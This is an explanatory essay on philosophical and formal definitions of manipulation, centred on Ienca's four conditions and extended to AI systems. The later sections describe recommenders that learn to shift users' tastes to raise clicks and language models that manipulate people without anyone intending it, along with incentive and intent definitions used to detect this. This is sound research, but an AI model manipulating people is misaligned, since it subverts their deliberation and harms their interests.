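# Marcello Ienca on AI manipulation and cognitive liberty

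## Ienca's four conditions for manipulation

In moral philosophy, manipulation is a way of influencing people that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that most people find objectionable. Philosophers do not agree on a more precise definition. The subject has drawn more attention since companies learned to use personal data and machine learning to choose what each person sees and when. Much of the recent literature concerns online and automated influence.

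Marcello Ienca is an ethicist of neurotechnology and artificial intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. His university profile credits him with pioneering work on neurorights, proposed rights that protect a person's brain and mind. His article *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (2023), published in the philosophy journal Topoi, is a narrative review that also proposes four requirements for manipulation: intentionality, asymmetry of outcome, non-transparency and violation of autonomy. Ienca then defines a digital form of manipulation and presents it as a violation of cognitive liberty, a proposed right to control one's own mind. The article's abstract lists the four requirements without explaining them, so the readings below are reconstructions.

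### Between persuasion and coercion

Influence is a broad, morally neutral category. A passenger who warns the driver of an obstacle influences the driver but does nothing wrong. The philosopher Michael Klenk borrows that example in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a post for Cardiff University, to argue that what matters is how one person influences another.

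Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define the two clearest ways to influence someone. Rational persuasion is an attempt to influence a person by offering reasons they can evaluate. Coercion restricts a person's options until the only rational choice left is the one the coercer wants. Someone robbed at gunpoint can still reason well, but has only terrible options.

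Much ordinary influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, last revised in March 2026, opens with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He has tried giving her reasons and is unwilling to force her, but he could still charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his option, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. One could reasonably call any of these manipulation.

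A definition of manipulation has to do more than place it between persuasion and coercion. Tom Beauchamp, writing on advertising in 1984, came close to defining it that way. He counted as manipulation any social influence that does not use reasons and leaves the person's options open. In *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024), Klenk objects that this is too broad. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is neither offering an argument nor threatening anyone, yet it would be odd to accuse him of manipulating the panel. A definition therefore has to distinguish nagging and guilt trips from influences such as dressing well.

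Much of what worries people about digital technology is neither coercion nor persuasion. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* points out that a music service that recommends songs does not coerce anyone into playing them. A company that makes a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel exploits people's habits and inattention rather than persuading them. Klenk cites this design, known in the trade as the roach motel.

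An invented case can illustrate all four of Ienca's conditions. A company sells travel insurance online. Its software infers from a visitor's searches that she is anxious, and the company has set the software to show anxious visitors a timer announcing that the offer ends in ten minutes. The timer is false and restarts when it reaches zero. She buys the policy for 60 euros. Without the timer, she would have compared policies and bought the same cover elsewhere for 45 euros. The company makes 20 euros on the sale.

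The inference about her mood is plausible. Susser and colleagues recount a 2017 newspaper report that, according to internal documents, Facebook could tell from young people's posts and activity when they felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at teenagers, but did not deny that it could.

### Intentionality

Intentionality requires that someone mean to influence the target, which excludes accidents. If a developer had left a test timer on the page by mistake, the visitor might still have hurried and overpaid, but nobody would have manipulated her.

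The intention required for manipulation could be understood in several ways. The company might intend only to sell her a policy, or it might also intend to rush her past the comparison she would otherwise make, or to make her come off worse. Suppose the company believes that its offer really does end in ten minutes, but a fault in the clock restarts the timer. The company then intends to influence her, and does so with false information, but it doesn't intend to mislead her or get around her judgement. Ienca's definition of digital manipulation requires a design aimed at bypassing reason and at an unequal result, which suggests that he has the more demanding intentions in mind.

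It is also unclear whose intention counts. Suppose the company's software tries out hundreds of page designs, keeps whichever sells most, and ends up showing false timers to anxious visitors without anyone having thought of it. Noggle describes a similar algorithm and asks whether it manipulates, given that a human designer who made the same choices plainly would. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can identify a manipulative intention. Ienca's condition could still cover the insurance company if its general aim of raising sales is enough, or if a manager sees what the software has found and leaves it running. Otherwise, the condition implies that no one has manipulated the visitor, even though she was treated the same way as if a person had chosen the design to manipulate her.

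### Asymmetry of outcome

*Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023), a study of manipulative interface design and EU consumer law, notes that intentionality and hiddenness are often treated as necessary for manipulation. Few of the definitions that Noggle surveys include a condition about outcomes. Ienca includes one, which requires the outcome for the person influenced to differ from the outcome for the influencer or a third party who benefits.

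Differ how? Let *g* be the change in the influencer's welfare that the influence brings about, and *t* the change in the target's, each measured against what would have happened without it. In the insurance case *g* is 20 euros and *t* is minus 15. The condition could then mean any of three things:

- *g* ≠ *t*: the two outcomes are unequal, in either direction.
- *g* > *t*: the influencer does better than the target.
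- *g* > 0 > *t*: the influencer gains and the target loses.

The insurance sale meets all three readings of the condition, so it doesn't distinguish them, but an honest sale does. If an honest seller gains 5 euros and the buyer gains 20, the outcomes are unequal, so a condition that required only unequal outcomes would exclude almost no transactions. Ienca's mention of a third party who benefits suggests that someone on the influencing side has to gain, but leaves open whether the target has to lose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, has very similar wording but specifies that the asymmetry must favour the AI, its designers or a third party. It also requires only that one could reasonably expect such a result, so a scheme that backfires on the schemer still qualifies.

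The condition is not met if the policy suits the visitor so well that she too ends up 20 euros better off. The outcomes are then equal, so the timer is no longer manipulation on Ienca's account, even though the company has told the same lie to the same anxious person for the same reason.

In a harder variant, a clinic rather than an insurer uses a false deadline to get an anxious patient to book a screening she keeps postponing. The patient benefits greatly and the clinic gains nothing, so the case meets only the weakest reading of the condition, bare inequality. Yet as Noggle observes, most people find it plausible that an act can be wrongfully manipulative even when it benefits its target and the manipulator means it to. A defender of Ienca's condition could reply that the clinic's deception is wrong enough in itself, and that "manipulation" is more useful as a word for exploitation. That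 choice is defensible, but it excludes well-meant manipulation from the definition.

### Non-transparency

Non-transparency requires that the influence not be apparent to the person influenced. This excludes many of Irving's tactics, such as nagging, because Tonya knows when he is nagging her and what he wants.

The insurance visitor sees the timer, but she does not know that the deadline is false, that software has classed her as anxious, or that the company shows timers to anxious people because they hurry. Some philosophers hold that the influence has to be hidden, and others that the intention does. Susser and colleagues set a stricter test, under which the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it by trying. The false deadline may not qualify by that test, since she could reload the page and watch the timer restart, but the profiling would, because nothing on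 the page reveals it.

Suppose the company prints a notice beside the timer, in large type, saying that the deadline is invented and that the customer is seeing it because she seems anxious. She reads the notice, but the timer still rattles her and she buys. Ienca's non-transparency condition is not met, so on his account she has not been manipulated. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation but not a necessary one, so on its account the notice would not rule out manipulation.

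The same words would be hard to call transparent if they appeared in the terms of service. In March 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, Ienca and Effy Vayena wrote in the Scientific American article *Cambridge Analytica and Online Manipulation* that most people accept such terms without even scrolling to the end. They doubted that this amounts to informed consent.

### Violation of autonomy

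Autonomy here is a person's capacity to govern their own thoughts and decisions, and this condition has the widest support of the four. *On manipulation by emotional AI*, a study of British adults' views, reports that scholars from various disciplines stress different components of manipulation but agree that it undermines autonomy. In the insurance case, the timer acts on the visitor's anxiety and so cuts short a comparison she would otherwise have made.

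It is hard to construct a case in which only this condition, the violation of autonomy, fails. Suppose that the visitor, who knows that she puts off purchases, asked the company months ago to hurry her with deadlines, true or false, whenever it saw fit. When the timer appears, she does not know that it is false or why it has come up now, and she overpays. The company still means to rush her, gains at her expense and conceals what it is doing when she makes her choice. But she authorised the method, so it is no longer obvious that the company has violated her autonomy. One could object that her authorisation also made the influence open, in which case the non-transparency condition fails too. If an influence that is intended, hidden and one-sided almost always violates autonomy, the autonomy requirement does little to pick out cases of manipulation, though it may explain what is wrong with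 them.

"Violation" can also be read descriptively, to mean that the influence impaired the person's deliberation, or morally, to mean that it wronged her. On the moral reading, nobody can show that the timer is manipulative without first showing that it is wrong. Allen Wood, whom Noggle quotes, objects to definitions of this kind. He wants words like "manipulation" to refer to facts about a situation, so that those facts can be reasons for condemning it.

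Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy. She argues that a manipulator does not take away the target's choice and typically counts on the target to make one. If she is right, the autonomy condition would exclude nearly every case that meets the other conditions. Noggle offers a reply on behalf of her opponents, which is that false beliefs damage a person's ability to achieve the ends she has chosen, and that this is a form of lost autonomy. The insurance case supports this reply, since the visitor wanted cheap cover and a false belief about the time available cost her 15 euros.

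### Digital manipulation

Ienca defines digital manipulation as any influence by digital means that someone has "intentionally designed to bypass reason" and to produce unequal outcomes between a data processor, or a third party that benefits, and the data subject, the person whose data it is. This definition keeps intentionality and asymmetry from his general account but omits non-transparency. The bypassing of reason plausibly replaces the fourth condition, the violation of autonomy.

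Whether an influence that bypasses reason must also be non-transparent depends on what "bypassing" means, and Noggle separates several senses. In the literal sense, an influence bypasses reason when it produces behaviour with no input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising to work. Such an influence would normally be hidden, but the insurance timer does not fit this sense, because the visitor does deliberate, though quickly and badly. In a looser sense, an influence bypasses reason when it escapes conscious attention, which makes it non-transparent. In a still looser sense, an influence bypasses reason when it brings something non-rational into deliberation. Graphic warnings about smoking can do that in full view, so this kind of bypassing does not imply non-transparency. In this last sense, the timer with the honest notice beside it would be digital manipulation without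 being manipulation, which cannot be what Ienca wants.

More likely, Ienca regards digital manipulation as a kind of manipulation that must meet all four conditions, and his definition states what is specific to it. His earlier writing fits this reading. In 2018 he and Vayena described online influence both as circumventing users' awareness and as bypassing their rational control, and they switched freely between the two descriptions.

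A second mismatch between the definition and the general account is whether manipulation has to succeed. The definition depends on design, so it still applies if the visitor laughs at the timer and closes the page, because the company built the timer to bypass her reason. Under the general account, the company has only attempted to manipulate her, because her autonomy is intact.

### A difference of degree

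Ienca concludes that manipulation through AI is not qualitatively different from manipulation between people in the physical world. A shop assistant might notice that a customer is nervous and falsely tell her that another buyer is on the way. He intends to rush her, profits at her expense, conceals the trick and cuts short her thinking. The insurance company does the same things with a timer, so the grounds for condemning the assistant also apply to the company.

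On Ienca's account, the technology changes the chance of getting past a person's cognitive defences, and with it the probability and severity of manipulation. He points to its pervasiveness, automaticity and opacity. The assistant works on one customer at a time and has to read each face. Software can show a timer to every visitor it classes as anxious, at any hour, without anyone deciding each case. The customer can also look at the assistant and doubt him, whereas the web visitor cannot inspect the profile that triggered the timer. Susser and colleagues add that digital platforms, unlike roadside billboards, adapt in real time to what they learn about a user and keep learning as the user responds.

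Ienca and Vayena had made a similar comparison in 2018. They wrote that attempts to manipulate other people's unconscious minds are as old as human history, and that Plato already warned against demagogues. But a demagogue in Athens had only the art of persuasion, while a modern one can also mine large datasets for people's weaknesses. They recalled that Facebook and researchers at Cornell University had altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 unaware users to observe changes in their emotions. The experiment is good evidence that a platform can influence many people without their knowledge, but weaker evidence that this influence changes their decisions, so Ienca is right to say only that these features *could* make manipulation more severe.

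He also writes that they may give rise to a new type of manipulation, which is in slight tension with the denial of any qualitative difference. The two claims are compatible if the type is new only in its means, as mail fraud was once a new type of fraud. Klenk similarly argues that online manipulation need not be a new phenomenon, but that influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion has become more significant.

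Automaticity is the feature that fits Ienca's account least well. The more a system finds its own ways of raising sales, the less anyone intends the particular influence it exerts, and unintended influence is not manipulation on Ienca's account. A company can run false timers for months without anyone having chosen them, whereas a shop assistant who invents a rival buyer does so intentionally.

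## Other philosophical definitions of manipulation

Most other definitions of manipulation have fewer conditions than Ienca's and include cases that his excludes, such as open guilt trips, sales tricks that software finds on its own, and deception that benefits its victim.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

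On the bypassing view, rational persuasion works through a person's reason, so manipulation presumably works around it. But when Irving exaggerates the advantages of his option, he gives Tonya false information to reason from, which doesn't bypass her reason. Some philosophers have therefore dropped the claim that manipulation bypasses reason but kept the idea that it works against reason. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons and turns it against her, so that she does something she lacks reason to do, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. His account fits the insurance case well, since the timer only works on a visitor who can reason about deadlines.

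Trickery accounts treat deception as one form of manipulation, which can induce any faulty state of mind and not only a false belief. Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who talks Othello into groundless jealousy over his wife. Philosophers who hold trickery accounts disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the state of mind as faulty or whether it must actually be faulty. The difference matters when a company sincerely believes the deadline it shows customers, but a broken clock has made it wrong.

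Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King illustrated the pressure view with a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best and could refuse it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Nagging and emotional blackmail work the same way. Few philosophers who discuss pressure claim that all manipulation takes this form.

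Manipulation can't be defined as trickery alone, because that leaves out nagging, or as pressure alone, because that leaves out Iago's deception of Othello. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined it as either one, which leaves it unclear why the same word should apply to both. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both work by inducing mistakes. The tricked person adopts a faulty state of mind, and the pressured person gives in against her own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argues instead that no set of conditions can define manipulation, and that influences are manipulative to the degree that they resemble the clearest cases.

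Ienca's account is partly a bypassing account and partly a trickery account. It excludes nearly all manipulation by pressure, because people under pressure usually know they are being pressured. He could avoid most counterexamples by following Cohen and treating his four conditions as marks of typical manipulation. But the account would then often not settle whether a given influence is manipulation, which is a drawback if manipulation is supposed to violate a right.

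### Five more specific definitions

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They start from the experience of people who learn they have been manipulated and feel played. Everyone is always under many influences, but a person who notices an influence can allow for it and count it among her reasons for acting. She can't do that with a hidden one, so part of the decision is no longer hers.

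In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), Michael Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has to do so. The insurance company manipulates visitors because it would have used its timer whether or not the timer gave them a reason to buy.

Klenk's best example comes from Moti Gorin. A politician finds that her voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office. She doesn't care about the environment herself and used the arguments only because they worked. Her arguments are sound and engage the voters' reason, yet she seems to have manipulated them, and her indifference explains why. Klenk's 2024 version of the view, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, no longer requires anyone to have an intention. An influence is manipulative if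 it has the function of affecting people and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain its form. This definition counts much ordinary selling as manipulation, which Klenk accepts because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. He is less comfortable with the possibility, raised in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), that the definition also makes generative AI manipulative whatever anyone uses it for.

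Jessica Pepp and three co-authors also define manipulation without requiring intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short statement of their view, gives two conditions. The influence must tend to bypass people's rational decision-making, and it must exist partly because it has that tendency.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, bases his definition on respect for people's capacity to choose reflectively. In his 2016 version, which Klenk quotes, an action counts as manipulative in so far as it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. This makes manipulation a matter of degree. Klenk objects that plenty of harmless influence doesn't appeal to reflection at all. A passenger's shouted warning is one example, though Sunstein could reply that it engages the driver's judgement "sufficiently" because it does so as much as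 the moment allows. In a 2025 book, Sunstein doubts that the everyday concept has a precise definition and argues that the law can manage with an approximate one.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a standard for AI-generated content that is deliberately stricter than the one people apply to each other. Under this standard, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. These are the choices a fully informed version of the person would endorse for her as she actually is, rather than the choices that version would make in her place, since someone who already knows everything would never gather information.

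Tarsney argues that people tolerate a lot of mild deception from one another. A carmaker, for example, may advertise a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Buyers expect this, and the damage stays limited because nobody is far cleverer than everyone else. He sets a strict standard because neither safeguard is reliable against software that can write a different message to each of millions of people. He keeps the conditions only semi-ideal so that researchers could put people in them and see what they choose. The insurance case is easy to judge, because a visitor with time and a list of prices would have taken the policy for 45 euros.

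These definitions give different answers to the three questions on which Ienca's account is most open to challenge.

| View | Must someone intend it? | Must it be hidden? | Must the target lose out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ienca | Yes | Yes | Outcomes must differ; perhaps yes |
| Susser and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Klenk | No; a function is enough | No | No |
| Pepp and colleagues | No | No | No |
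| Sunstein (2016) | Not specified | No | No |
| Tarsney, for AI content | No | No | No, but she would not endorse the choice |

### Must someone intend it?

Pepp and colleagues imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows users of all political views extremist videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some users like the videos, and others are disgusted but can't look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen.

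On Ienca's account, this isn't digital manipulation, because nobody designed the algorithm to bypass reason. The objection is that the disgusted viewers are in the same position as if someone had planned it.

One reply is that the designers' intentions suffice, because people who say that an algorithm manipulates them mean that its makers do. This works for a company that orders false timers, but the engineer only intended to show people things they would like. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish a general requirement, that a manipulator act intentionally, from a specific one, that she intend something in particular, such as leading the target astray. The engineer meets the general requirement but not the specific one. Ienca could adopt only the general requirement and rely on his other conditions to exclude everything except accidents. But he would then have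 to rewrite his definition of digital manipulation, which requires a design intended to bypass reason.

Ienca could also loosen the requirement. Marcia Baron thinks people manipulate someone if they try to get that person to do what they want and are reckless about the means. By that standard, a company that tunes its software to increase viewing time and never checks what people are watching would be manipulating them. The engineer would count as a manipulator only if she should have foreseen the result.

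Baron also gives the best argument for keeping some intention in the definition of manipulation. It would be odd to apologise for manipulating a friend by saying that one hadn't realised one was doing it. Kate Manne's counterexample is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. But Joan may well have an aim that she hides from herself, so the example shows at most that the intention need not be conscious.

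Dropping intention altogether creates a different problem, which Pepp and colleagues illustrate with Daniel, who is three months sober. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger has affected him without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him. Their second condition excludes this case. The effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way, whereas the algorithm shows the extremist videos because they keep people watching.

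That condition may still be too weak. A baby's cry moves adults before they have thought about it, and babies plausibly cry as they do partly because it has that effect, but few people would call a newborn manipulative. Even so, an account that doesn't require intention describes what happened to the Instagram users better than one on which they weren't manipulated.

Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) separates the conditions for manipulating someone from the conditions for being manipulated, which suggests a compromise. Ienca could keep intention as a condition for manipulating someone and still grant that the users were manipulated, although nobody manipulated them. This would be awkward for him, however, because a right to control one's own mind ought to matter most to the person who is manipulated.

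### Must it be hidden?

Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty and thinks she should. Janice cancels the trip. Barnhill thinks such guilt trips can be obvious to their targets. If Janice sees exactly what Mike is doing, the non-transparency condition isn't met, so by Ienca's definition Mike hasn't manipulated her.

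Susser and colleagues reply that in such cases the target has usually seen through an attempt at covert influence. Once she knows about the influence, it becomes one more thing for her to consider. A person who does this often is manipulative in that he keeps trying to manipulate people, but he succeeds only when they don't notice. This account is plausible for a clumsy flatterer, but Mike isn't trying to hide anything, and seeing what he is up to doesn't make Janice feel less guilty.

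Another of Gorin's examples, which Klenk also uses, is harder for Ienca. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret that he wants her to relapse. She does, and he is set to get the job. He acts intentionally, gains at her expense and undermines her control over her own life. Only secrecy is missing, and it is hard to believe that he isn't manipulating her just because he is open about it.

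Klenk also makes a more theoretical objection: if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target uncovers it, even by luck. That seems to make the victim partly responsible for preventing it, and it encourages governments to educate the public instead of regulating companies. This objection is less convincing than the examples. Deception also depends on the victim, since a person who sees through a lie isn't deceived, but that doesn't make victims responsible for the lies they are told.

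The best argument for requiring secrecy is that it distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence. Klenk states this argument fairly before rejecting it. If the influence is open and the target goes along willingly, it is unclear what is wrong with it. If she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. But this leaves out people who, like Janice, give in to an influence they recognise and resent although they had an acceptable alternative, which in her case was going to New York.

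Secrecy isn't enough to make an influence manipulative either. Klenk points out that a nurse who helps during an operation without the patient noticing isn't manipulating the patient. Ienca's definition gets this case right because the nurse's help doesn't violate the patient's autonomy. Susser and colleagues' definition also gets it right, because the nurse doesn't exploit any weakness in the patient's decision-making. The example is a problem only for the view that all hidden influence is manipulation.

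### Must the manipulator gain at the target's expense?

A cafeteria manager puts the salads at eye level and the cakes lower down so that customers will eat better. This is a nudge, Sunstein and Richard Thaler's term for arranging a choice to steer people without removing options. Suppose the customers don't notice, they become healthier, and the manager gains nothing.

The nudge isn't manipulation on Ienca's account, unless mere inequality is enough to meet his asymmetry condition. Susser and colleagues find the nudge plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias, but they add that its benefits may justify it.

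Defenders of nudging often point out that a manager has to put something at eye level. Noggle answers with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people and uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse choosing it for its effect. The example shows that the manager needs a justification, but not that the nudge is manipulation.

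Jongepier and Klenk offer a possible defence of the view that manipulation always harms its target. The influence itself might be against the customers' interests, even if the meal is good for them, because there were better ways to influence them. But if every manipulative influence harms people simply by being manipulative, a separate condition about outcomes adds nothing. They also note that coercion usually leaves people worse off, so a bad outcome can't distinguish manipulation from coercion.

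Tarsney rejects harm as the test for a different reason. If AI systems were free to mislead people for their own good, their developers or regulators would have to decide what is good for everyone else. His own standard depends on what each person would endorse. By that standard, the manager's shelf arrangement in the cafeteria wouldn't count as manipulating a customer who, on reflection, wants to eat more salad, but it would count as manipulating one who has thought about it and prefers cake. That seems right about whose wishes the manager has overridden, but it is less satisfying as an account of the method, which was the same for both customers.

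### Is manipulation wrong by definition?

If the "violation" in Ienca's fourth condition is meant morally, then manipulation is wrong by definition, as murder is. Wood objects to such definitions, and an example from Jongepier and Klenk illustrates the objection. If manipulation were wrong by definition, telling someone that social media manipulates people would no longer explain what is wrong with social media.

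The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways to define manipulation: as wrongful influence, or by a feature, such as deception, that people have separate reasons to object to. Interference with someone's decision can be such a feature. The second kind of definition creates a presumption against manipulation that other considerations can outweigh. For example, most people would forgive an interrogator who manipulated a terrorist into revealing where she had hidden a bomb.

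Manipulation that supports autonomy is a harder case for Ienca's fourth condition. In Noggle's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. If autonomy means living by one's own considered choices, Irving has protected Tonya's autonomy, so by Ienca's condition he hasn't manipulated her. One could answer that he briefly interfered with her autonomy while strengthening it overall. That saves the condition, but "violation" then covers any interference with a single decision, which is much less serious than the word suggests.

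Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that philosophers have misidentified what makes manipulation wrong. On her view, as Noggle summarises it, manipulation is never wrong in itself. When it is wrong, that is because it infringes some other right, not because of its effect on the target's deliberation. Noggle replies that she has to find an infringed right in every clearly wrongful case, and that there must be independent reason to believe each of those rights exists.

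If Gibert is correct, Ienca can't establish a violation of cognitive liberty just by showing that an influence meets his four conditions. He would first have to show that people have a right to cognitive liberty, without relying on the intuition that manipulation is wrong. He might not need that right in the insurance case, since a right not to be deceived already covers the false deadline. Mike's guilt trip is harder for Gibert. Mike doesn't lie or make a threat, so Gibert has to name another right that he infringed or accept that he didn't wrong Janice.

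## Formal definitions and manipulation without a human manipulator

AI researchers who define manipulation are mostly concerned with cases like the Instagram engineer's, in which software learns to influence people in ways that nobody planned. They can't establish the software's intent by asking it, so they look for definitions based on its training or behaviour.

### Four axes

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe possible notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward, the score that training pushes it to increase. It has intent if one can understand its behaviour as planning how the influence will affect some objective, whether or not it has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system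 is trying to change them. For harm, they discuss a counterfactual test, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one combination of these. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) bases its definition on the first three: a system manipulates if it acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone, intentionally and covertly.

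Carroll and colleagues' axes resemble Ienca's four conditions. Covertness is close to his non-transparency, but the other matches are looser. Carroll and colleagues look for intent in the system, whereas Ienca, in his definition of digital manipulation, looks for it in the design, and therefore in the designers.

Ienca's asymmetry of outcome has no exact counterpart in the formal definitions, because an incentive is different from a realised gain. Suppose the insurance company trains its software to raise sales, and false timers raise them, but so many customers later demand refunds that the company loses money. The software has an incentive to use the timers, although the company gains nothing. A company can also profit from a trick its software had no incentive to use, such as when a chatbot imitates the pushy salesmen in its training data.

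Harm is also different from violated autonomy. The clinic that uses a false deadline to get a patient screened leaves her better off, so it passes the counterfactual test even though it interfered with her decision. An honest adviser whose tip loses a client money fails the test without violating the client's autonomy. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) address this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it subverts a person's deliberation, but it does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the result is bad for her. Process harm is closer to Ienca's fourth condition.

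### A definition without intent

Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, had already proposed a definition for systems that communicate in language. A system's communication is manipulative if a human registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, for any of three reasons: the communication bypassed her rational deliberation, it gave her a faulty mental state, or the system pressured her by attaching a penalty to refusal. The definition joins the three families of philosophical accounts with "or" so that it covers all three.

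Kenton and colleagues leave out intent and use benefit to separate manipulation from error. They measure benefit by the system's own objective, such as a higher reward. Their definition still applies if software has learned to show false timers because they raise sales and nobody at the company has noticed. The visitor responds to the timer because of a false belief, and her response raises the software's score.

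The definition is broad. Kenton and colleagues concede that it includes graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and perhaps a joke that depends on a momentary false belief. They accept this because, for safety purposes, they would rather know about all such behaviour and decide afterwards how to respond. This breadth is reasonable for a warning system, but it makes the definition a poor guide to when somebody has violated a right.

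The definition may also be too narrow. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system's objective doesn't fully explain how its behaviour arose. A language model that has only learned to predict text gets no reward from a reader's response. If it imitates a con artist's letter and the reader sends money, her response doesn't benefit the model in the required sense, so the letter isn't manipulative by this definition.

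### Incentives in a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph that represents a system's decisions, the variables they affect and the utility the system is trained to increase. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use one to analyse a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to clicks, because posts can change what interests people.

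A hypothetical example with two posts shows how the second path matters. Post A gets 0.6 expected clicks now and does not change the user's tastes, so a later post also gets 0.6. Post B gets only 0.5 now, but it shifts her tastes so that the later post gets 0.9.

| | Clicks now | Clicks later | Total | Total if her tastes had not shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Post B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

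A recommender that maximises total clicks shows her B, although she prefers A today. One that counted only immediate clicks would show her A. Carroll and colleagues note that several platforms have considered optimising for longer-term results, partly to reduce clickbait, and that this gives their systems more opportunity to improve those results by changing people.

Everitt and colleagues call the relevant property an instrumental control incentive. Let *U* be the system's utility and *X* a variable such as the user's tastes, and write *X*(*d*) for the value *X* would take if the system made decision *d*. The system has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, under every optimal policy, there is a *d* for which

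E[*U* with *X* set to *X*(*d*)] ≠ E[*U*],

where everything except *X* and its effects stays as the policy has it, and both expectations take account of what the system knows when it decides. In the example, the optimal choice is B, with an expected utility of 1.4. If her tastes were as A would have left them, showing B would yield 1.1. The two numbers differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her tastes.

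Everitt and colleagues also prove that one can tell from the diagram alone, without any numbers, whether such an incentive is possible. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. "Admits" means that some model with those arrows has the incentive. If shifted tastes happened to leave later clicks at 0.6, there would be no incentive even though the path remained.

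### Why an incentive doesn't show manipulation

Even where an incentive exists, a system may not act on it. Carroll and colleagues mention as reasons limited data, too little training and the possibility that training settles on a mediocre strategy. A recommender that hasn't tried B on enough users won't learn that B leads to higher reward later.

When a system does act on the incentive, the influence may be welcome. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve a pupil's results has an instrumental control incentive on what she knows, and would be useless without it. The same diagram also describes a recommender that makes its users angry because angry people click more, since in both cases the path to the system's goal runs through the person's state of mind.

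Manipulation does not require an incentive either, since a system with random settings could produce a perfectly manipulative message by extraordinary coincidence. Carroll and colleagues raise this case but expect training incentives to account for a significant share of the manipulation systems learn in practice. Incentives are therefore more useful for predicting and preventing manipulation than for defining it.

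### When a system intends an effect

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner define intent causally, in a way that requires more than an incentive. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), they start from the idea that a person intends to affect an outcome if she would not have acted had her action made no difference to it. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would stay at home if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant the bomb if Sibella were going to die anyway. He therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies, but not whether Sibella does.

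More exactly, an agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of variables if the set meets two conditions or is part of a larger set that meets both. The first is that, with those variables fixed at the values *a* would give them, some alternative action is at least as good for the agent as *a*. The second is that no smaller set of variables meets the first condition. The provision for larger sets covers the case where Louis wants both of them dead and would plant the bomb to kill either one.

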